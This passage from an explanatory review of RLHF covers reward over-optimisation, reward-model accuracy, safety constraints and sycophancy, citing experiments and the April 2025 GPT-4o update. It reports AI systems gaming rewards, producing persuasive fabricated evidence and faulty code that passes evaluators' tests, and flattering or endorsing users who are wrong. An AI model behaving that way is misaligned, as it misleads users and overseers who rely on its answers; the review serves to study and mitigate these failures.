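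The two kinds of reward differ when every answer in a group is wrong. A reliable verifier gives them all zero, so the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO. A reward model will usually score some higher than others, and training then makes the wrong answer it scores highest more likely. This follows from how the methods work, though none of these experiments tested it.

Despite the random-reward results, human feedback can be better than noise because people's choices consistently favour certain kinds of answer. Much of what they judge, such as tone or when to refuse, can't be checked against an answer key. A base model may be able to write both a careful reply and a reckless one to someone in distress. Training that makes the careful reply far more likely is valuable even if it adds no new ability.

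### Fields with little pre-training text

A model's training data may contain very little about a rare disease or the tenancy law of a small country. If the model almost never gives the right answer on such a subject, having people compare more of its answers would do little to help. Even experts would mostly be choosing between wrong answers.

In Mao and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, two model versions with the same score responded very differently to reinforcement learning, which suggests that a developer cannot predict from a low score alone whether it will help. A short trial run would be more informative. If it fails, the developer probably needs to supply the missing knowledge first, through further training on text from the field, varied worked cases written by experts, or examples from a model that is already competent in the subject. The studies here did not test this approach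 in medicine or law, so it is an inference from mathematics and puzzles.

A good assistant's style generalises to new subjects more easily than its knowledge does. The thousand examples in LIMA were enough to teach a model a confident, well-organised style across many subjects. A model can therefore discuss an obscure tenancy law as fluently as a subject it knows well.

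## When does a higher reward stop meaning a better answer?

A reward model may be no better than the person who asked at judging whether an answer about tenancy law is correct. It learned from a limited set of comparisons which features of answers predicted people's choices. If the careful answers in its training data also tended to be long, then length predicts those choices almost as well as care does and is much easier to detect. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a higher score by exploiting shortcuts like this one. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the score after the answers have stopped improving.

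Rare errors in a reward model can do much more harm once a program searches for high scores. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are wrong but the reward model scores them above all the others. A user who gets one random answer sees one of these answers 1% of the time. With best-of-128 selection, which returns the highest-scoring of 128 candidates, the user sees one if any candidate is of this kind, which happens 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72%, of the time.

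### Length, layout and other shortcuts

Writing longer answers is the best-known way for a policy to raise its reward without improving its answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention that policies trained the same way as InstructGPT sometimes wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. If the longer answer won every comparison in a reward model's training data, nothing in that data trains the model to lower the score when an answer becomes too long.

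Experts' choices also correlate with presentation. *MedArena* (2026), which collected preferences from 305 clinicians, found that they tended to choose answers with more bold text. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons by clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than those two ratings did. Clarity and completeness are merits in a medical answer, so this doesn't mean that the clinicians chose on looks alone. But the most preferred model had harmlessness failures in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 6.8% for a model near the bottom of the ranking. The models answered different sets of cases, so these figures can't show which is safer, but a model can evidently have a high preference score despite a high rate of harmful answers.

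Developers can try to reward factual accuracy directly, but a model can raise those rewards without becoming more accurate, too. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that several of these rewards credited length, format or brevity. One reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, because its factuality term outweighed its relevance term. Another checked facts against Wikipedia pages looked up by title, which failed on ordinary questions because they don't come with a title.

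### Measuring the rise and fall

To measure over-optimisation directly, researchers would need people to judge answers at many points during training, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of each answer. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

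The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and R is the improvement over the starting model. The constant a sets how fast quality improves early on, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, which is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1). That is the peak, and its height is b times d.

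With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, values chosen for illustration, the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True improvement R |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 13.6 | 1.25 |
| 7.4 | 54.6 | 1.48 |
| 14.8 | 218 | 0.91 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

Stopping at half the best distance loses about 15% of the possible gain, and going to twice the best distance loses about 39%. These percentages hold for any positive a and b, so it is safer for a developer who can't locate the peak to stop early than late.

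Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a smaller b, while a barely changed. In the example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.18 raises the peak from 1.48 to 1.86. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at about the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

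Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality by itself. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent noise, both following bell curves with the same variance, then quality would rise on average by half as much as the score and would never fall as the score rose. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do.

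### What later experiments changed

DPO has no separate reward model, but it over-optimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods followed the same curve, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only shortcut the models learn.

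Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With few comparisons, letting the policy move further brings no improvement and risks over-optimisation, so K should grow only as fast as log M. More data therefore brings steeply diminishing returns. In the simplest version of the theory, where every answer compared is relevant to every prompt, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit by only about a quarter.

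Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the best achievable gold scores closely, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, a curve in log M fitted about as well as a curve in the square root of M. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they have not yet tested the rule on reinforcement learning or human judgements.

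### How accurate are reward models?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the model has to score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the percentage correct for two specialised reward models and two general-purpose models acting as judges. The overall average also includes two other kinds of task.

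| Model | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit (72B) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

These scores are from mid-2025, and newer models probably do better, but *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still included the benchmark among its tests in September 2026. Even the model with the best factuality score preferred an inaccurate answer on about one prompt in eight. The labels are also imperfect. Two language models decided which answers were accurate, and people only spot-checked the results, so an answer could be labeled correct if both models missed its error.

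Specialist questions can be harder for a model judge. *CLR-voyance* (2026) compared such judges with clinicians' consensus on answers to clinical cases. In one comparison, GPT-5 chose its own answer every time it expressed a preference, and the clinicians disagreed every time. On a set of obesity cases, all the judges agreed with the clinicians 72% to 80% of the time. Predicting what a particular person would prefer is also difficult. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on this task, the best model scored below 76% in every subject area.

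In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, then fine-tuned it on human rankings. They report 81.0% accuracy on science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward models. But the model scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which probably accounts for some of the gain. In a specialist field, someone still has to supply a good reference.

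A reward model's high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that training with it will produce a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of best-of-N selection well, but Malik and colleagues found that a top scorer can still be a poor choice for reinforcement learning if it comes from a different model family than the policy. Benchmarks also use a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones and shifts towards those that the reward model overrates.

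### When the human judge is the weak point

Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's judgement as the truth, so their curve leaves out labellers' mistakes. A reward model that perfectly copied a labeller's judgement would still reward a wrong answer that convinced the labeller. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes such answers more common.

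In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was correct and could consult the story. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model for this task and another with a general reward model trained on people's votes on chatbot answers. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers rewarded the model when its programs passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

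RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their answers more often. The last two columns give the percentage of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
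| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. The trained models' arguments for wrong options were more consistent and contained more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

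A later re-examination casts doubt on how much of this is due to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. They estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward models never received the story, so training could teach the policy to sound right without teaching it to answer correctly.

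Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but they supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They had the computing budget to rerun only the experiment with the general reward model, and they did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human judges often lack the full context too.

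The re-examination doesn't dispute that the evaluators accepted more wrong answers, but it undermines the claim that a well-run training process would produce models like these. The original experiment is better evidence of what happens when neither the policy nor the judge can check the facts. A labeller without medical training who compares two answers about a drug interaction is in much the same position as that judge, though the size of the effect there is unknown.

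### Fresh comparisons, several judges and automatic checks

One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Meta did for Llama 2. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra improvement of b × d × log k. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the improvement at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to 3.53. This is only a prediction, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail once the rounds get short enough. New comparisons also can't correct a mistake that the labellers keep making.

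Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. Suppose three models give a sound answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a padded one 3.0, 0.2 and 0.4. The padded answer has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, but the sound one wins if each answer is judged by its lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024), who found that such groups reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that they don't eliminate reward hacking. Some reward hacking is to be expected when all the models learn from the same labellers, because if those labellers favoured long answers, every model is likely to favour them too.

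Verifiers replace the human judge with a program that checks the answer. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. Models can still exploit a weak verifier, as they did with the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Many questions in medicine, mental health and law have no answer that a program can check.

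### Limits in place of a blended score

If a single score combines helpfulness and safety, enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose the score is helpfulness minus harm. An answer with 5 points for helpfulness and 3 for harm scores 2, which beats a harmless answer with 1 point for helpfulness. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It then trains the policy to maximise average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit.

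The limit works only as well as the cost model measures harm. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted more to alarming words than to meaning. It rated a reply as unsafe even though the reply refused to help someone obtain government data and called the attempt "dangerous and unethical". Comparisons are also poorly suited to a safety limit because they show which of two answers is worse, but not whether either is unsafe. A harmless answer can end up above the limit just because labellers compared it with even safer ones.

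Pandit and colleagues instead trained their cost model on answers labelled safe or unsafe. They also replaced Safe RLHF's constantly adjusted penalty with a fixed one that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's answers about 60% of the time. But the limit still applies to the average. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero.

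### What a statistical safety guarantee covers

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test with a statistical guarantee. They set aside some prompts, train the policy on the rest under a deliberately strict limit, and then measure the cost of its answers to the prompts they set aside. The policy passes only if

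average cost + t × s / √m ≤ limit

where m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the confidence required. If the policy fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.10, s is 1.5 and the required confidence is 95%, which makes t about 1.65. With 1,000 test prompts, the left-hand side is −0.02 and the policy passes. With 400 prompts, it is +0.02 and the same policy fails, because the sample is too small to rule out an average above the limit.

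The procedure guarantees at most a 5% chance of releasing a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit. It doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of answers are harmful, or limit how bad the worst one could be. The guarantee is also approximate, because this version of the test assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable only for large samples. Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability.

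The guarantee holds only for prompts from the same source as the test prompts, so a test on everyday requests doesn't cover a service for people in a mental-health crisis. Also, "cost" means the score from a cost model trained on people's judgements of which answer was more harmful. If those people could not recognise a dangerous dose, a policy that recommends one could pass the test by a wide margin.

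## Why do models trained on approval agree with users who are wrong?

Labellers who can't recognise a mistake may reward it by accident or because it agrees with the person who asked. A model trained on such choices can become sycophantic, which means it endorses a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and neither is an error the model would have made whatever the user believed.

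Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the first systematic evidence of this tendency in 2022. They asked models trained with RLHF to answer multiple-choice questions from users who first described themselves and their views on subjects such as politics or philosophy. The models tended to repeat the user's view, and larger models did so more. But few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way, so it was unclear how much this mattered in ordinary use.

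A year later, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants that were then on the market: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They found sycophancy in four situations:

- The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative feedback if the user disliked it.
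- When a user met a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised, and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.
- When a user suggested a wrong answer but added that they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. GPT-4 was the least affected.
- When a user named the wrong author of a famous poem, the assistants often analysed it under that name.

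The researchers had checked that each assistant could name the right poet when asked, so ignorance does not explain the last result.

These tests all involve a claim someone can look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model both contradicts and flatters them.

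### What raters and reward models prefer

Developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the preference data. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A simple statistical model predicted from these features which answer people had chosen, and it was right on 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

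Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters therefore mildly preferred answers that agreed with the user, and they also preferred truthful ones.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether reward models favor agreement over accuracy by comparing answers that endorsed 266 misconceptions with answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time, though this may be partly because the bare corrections contained so little information. It usually scored a correction higher than the endorsement when the correction also explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored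 the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

Crowd workers also tended to prefer the correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the false beliefs, and they could not look anything up, so they probably chose some endorsements because they could not tell that the endorsements were wrong. The researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts at each endorsement, which made the endorsements unusually persuasive, so the experiment is better evidence about how people judge highly persuasive flattery than about how they judge typical answers.

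### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it. For any one prompt,

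change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

Both the covariance and Z, the average of e^(r/β), run over the starting model's answers. Z is always positive, so training increases agreement exactly when agreement and e^(r/β) are positively correlated. If the starting model agrees with probability p, the change can also be written as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among the corrections.

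Suppose the reward model scores every answer that agrees with the user 1 and every correction 0. Under Bradley-Terry, raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 73% of the time. The table shows how often the language model agrees after training.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 99.6% |

At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, in both rows. Odds of 1 to 4 become almost 2 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only about 1 to 13. Firm prior knowledge therefore protects a model, because if it almost never agrees with a false belief, training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. The factor p(1 − p) captures this, since it is close to zero when p is. At β = 0.1, however, the protection has almost disappeared.

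A much weaker bias can have the same effect if the penalty is weak too. If raters choose agreement only 55% of the time, the reward gap is 0.2. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, that gap raises a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 65%.

When β is large, whether agreement rises or falls depends on which group of answers has the higher average reward, but when β is small, the highest individual rewards matter more. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 3. Starting from 20%, agreement rises to 23% at β = 2 but falls to 4% at β = 0.5, because most of the probability moves to the few excellent corrections. A few overrated agreeing answers could attract most of the probability in the same way, and over-optimisation would then take the form of sycophancy.

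The gap in reward between agreeing with a user and correcting them comes from comparisons between the two kinds of answer. In each such pair, a share P of raters chooses the agreeing answer. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, the reward model will score agreement higher on average exactly when the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over the pairs is positive.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a user who is wrong. Raters may find that answer kinder or more supportive, or they may share the user's false belief. If shared false beliefs are an important cause, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers. The researchers did not test this conjecture.

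Researchers tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake over answers that correct it, using prompts from the question sets of Sharma and colleagues. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and hesitantly suggests that it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

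As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A model trained with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the SFT model it came from. These results support the theory's main prediction, although the reward models were small (at most about 7 billion parameters). The researchers produced the two sets of answers with different instructions and did not control for length or warmth, so some of the measured bias may be a preference for an encouraging style.

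### A penalty for agreement

The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA, with λ = β log(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty is zero. In the example with β = 0.5, m₁ is e² and m₀ is 1, so the penalty λ is 1. This cancels the extra point for agreement, and the model still agrees 20% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. Training can still make a clear correction more likely than a muddled one.

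The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but does not remove any that was present at the start. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, even when an answer only implies it. A policy could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal from the reward.

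### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By 27 April, the company had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

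The update combined several changes, including more recent data and new ways to use feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI also acknowledged that designing a default personality to be supportive can have unintended side effects.

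OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it on the strength of their approval, which was the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the problem.

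OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the individual changes, so the thumbs ratings' contribution is unknown. But the episode fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues. It also suggests that reinforcement learning can limit sycophancy, since OpenAI credits its main reward signal with doing so.

### What agreement does to users

Cheng and colleagues measured social sycophancy in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements that mention potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature.

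On the advice requests, models endorsed the user's actions 48 percentage points more often than people did, which the paper reports as 48% more. A preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives rates of 39% for people and between 77% and 94% for the models. The models' average was about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The paper's headline figure of 49%, which covers all three collections, also makes sense only as percentage points.

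The rates count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, and most answers did neither. As a share of all answers, explicit endorsements were slightly less common from two of the smaller models than from people, but still more common from the other nine.

The models cleared the writer in 51% of the Reddit conflicts, although the community had judged the writer wrong in every one. This shows that the models often disagree with the community, but it is weaker evidence that they favour the user. They could answer only "wrong" or "not wrong", so random answers would also have cleared about half of the writers. On the statements about harmful actions, the models' endorsement rate averaged 47%, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.

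Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table compares people who received agreeable replies with people who received critical ones. Its figures are relative changes in average ratings, not percentage points.

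| Rating | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. A warmer tone did not change the effect on participants' judgements. Neither did believing that a human had written the reply, so being told that the advice came from an AI did not protect them.

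People also rated the quality of the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher. In the conversations about real conflicts, they trusted the agreeable chatbot 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Training a model on ratings like these would directly reward sycophancy.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effect of agreement with the effect of criticism. The results would look the same if the critical chatbot made some people apologise for things that were not their fault, particularly in the real conflicts, where no outsider had judged who was at fault. The experiments also measured people's intentions just after one exchange, not what they later did. They are good evidence that a chatbot's stance can change how people see a dispute, but they do not show how much harm everyday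 use does.

### Causes other than human preferences

Human preferences are probably not the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so pre-training and supervised fine-tuning must have contributed. Best-of-N selection with the same reward model even reduced two forms, including agreement with suggested answers. The researchers respond that training would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly discouraged it.

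Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, challenge the idea that raters generally reward flattery. They had a language model grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. The table compares the grades of the preferred and rejected answers.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
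| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was modest and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with accurate factual claims. On mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own questions, while the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF only played the part of the user. The gap between these two datasets fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

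Even a weak preference for agreement in the data could lead a model to agree with users who are wrong, because RLHF can amplify it. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that even if most of those answers deserved to win, a reward model could learn to reward agreement in general. They did not train any models on these datasets, so they could not check whether this happens.

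Replacing people with a model judge does not necessarily help. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 such rubrics, one at a time, and on 20 that favoured the opposite values.

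After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values. The first group agreed more in all 20 pairs, and the average gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. But the researchers had searched for values that would lead a judge to favour sycophancy, and values picked at random had mixed effects. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meaning rubric can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice.

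Reinforcement learning can also reduce sycophancy if the reward is different. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained a model on true-or-false questions without human preferences or an answer key. The model answered each question many times under pressure from a user, and each time it also predicted how all its answers to that question would split between "true" and "false". An answer received a higher reward if it was more common than predicted. For example, if 60% of the answers were "false" and every prediction was 50%, "false" would receive log(0.6 / 0.5), or 0.18, and "true" would receive log(0.4 / 0.5), or −0.22. A second part of the reward favoured accurate predictions.

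With this training, the model under pressure changed its answer 4% of the time instead of 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Training on an answer key worked about as well. The method needs questions with a small set of possible answers, so it would not transfer easily to a conversation about a family dispute. Still, these results are good evidence that the problem comes from what is rewarded and not from reinforcement learning itself.

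### User profiles and recent models

Some causes arise only after training. Many assistants store information about their users and add it to the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement, each written as if from an invented user. A language model graded the replies, and its judgements matched people's on about 92% of the examples checked.

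When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, with several Claude models close to zero. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. A profile of a different person had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced the rate, so the increase seems to come from information about the user and not just from a longer prompt.

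These messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the rates do not measure how common it is in ordinary use. Developers had also released newer models by the time the study appeared in October 2026. But the rates varied widely among models of similar age, which shows that sycophancy is not inevitable with current training methods, most of which include some form of learned preference.

The models were most sycophantic towards users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, the average rate was 34.2% when users signalled that they were closed to other views and 14.0% when they signalled that they were open. Profiles raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points whether the user's claim was of medium or high consequence.

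## What happens to the variety of a model's answers and to its confidence?

Training that makes higher-reward answers, such as agreeable ones, more likely also makes other answers less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A model whose probability is concentrated in this way gives similar answers each time it is asked the same question, and it can appear more confident than it should.

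### How a reward concentrates probability

Under the formula for the ideal policy, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. Suppose a question about family duty has two reasonable answers, the starting model gives each half the time, and 55% of raters prefer the first, which means a reward gap of 0.2. At β = 1, the trained model gives the first answer 55% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1 it does so 88% of the time, and at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, more than 99.99% of the time. These figures assume that training runs long enough to reach the ideal policy.

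Training can make a model overconfident even when the reward is always accurate. Suppose a model answers many equally hard questions, giving its first choice 70% of the time and its second choice 30% of the time. Its probabilities match its accuracy, because the first choice is right on 70% of the questions and the second on 30%. If a verifier awards one point for each correct answer, this mixture earns an average of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 points, while always giving the first choice earns 0.70. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives the first choice 99% of the time. The model is now right more often, about 70% of the time, but its probabilities, if read as confidence, suggest that it is almost certain.

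*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not change. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward. An answer with a reward of 2 should then appear twice as often as one with a reward of 1, instead of replacing it.

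The formula leaves the relative probability of two equally rewarded answers unchanged, but real training may not. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe a cycle in which the correct solutions a model produces most often during training receive the most reinforcement and so become even more common. Rarer solutions can disappear even though a verifier would give them the full reward.

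### First measurements of lost variety

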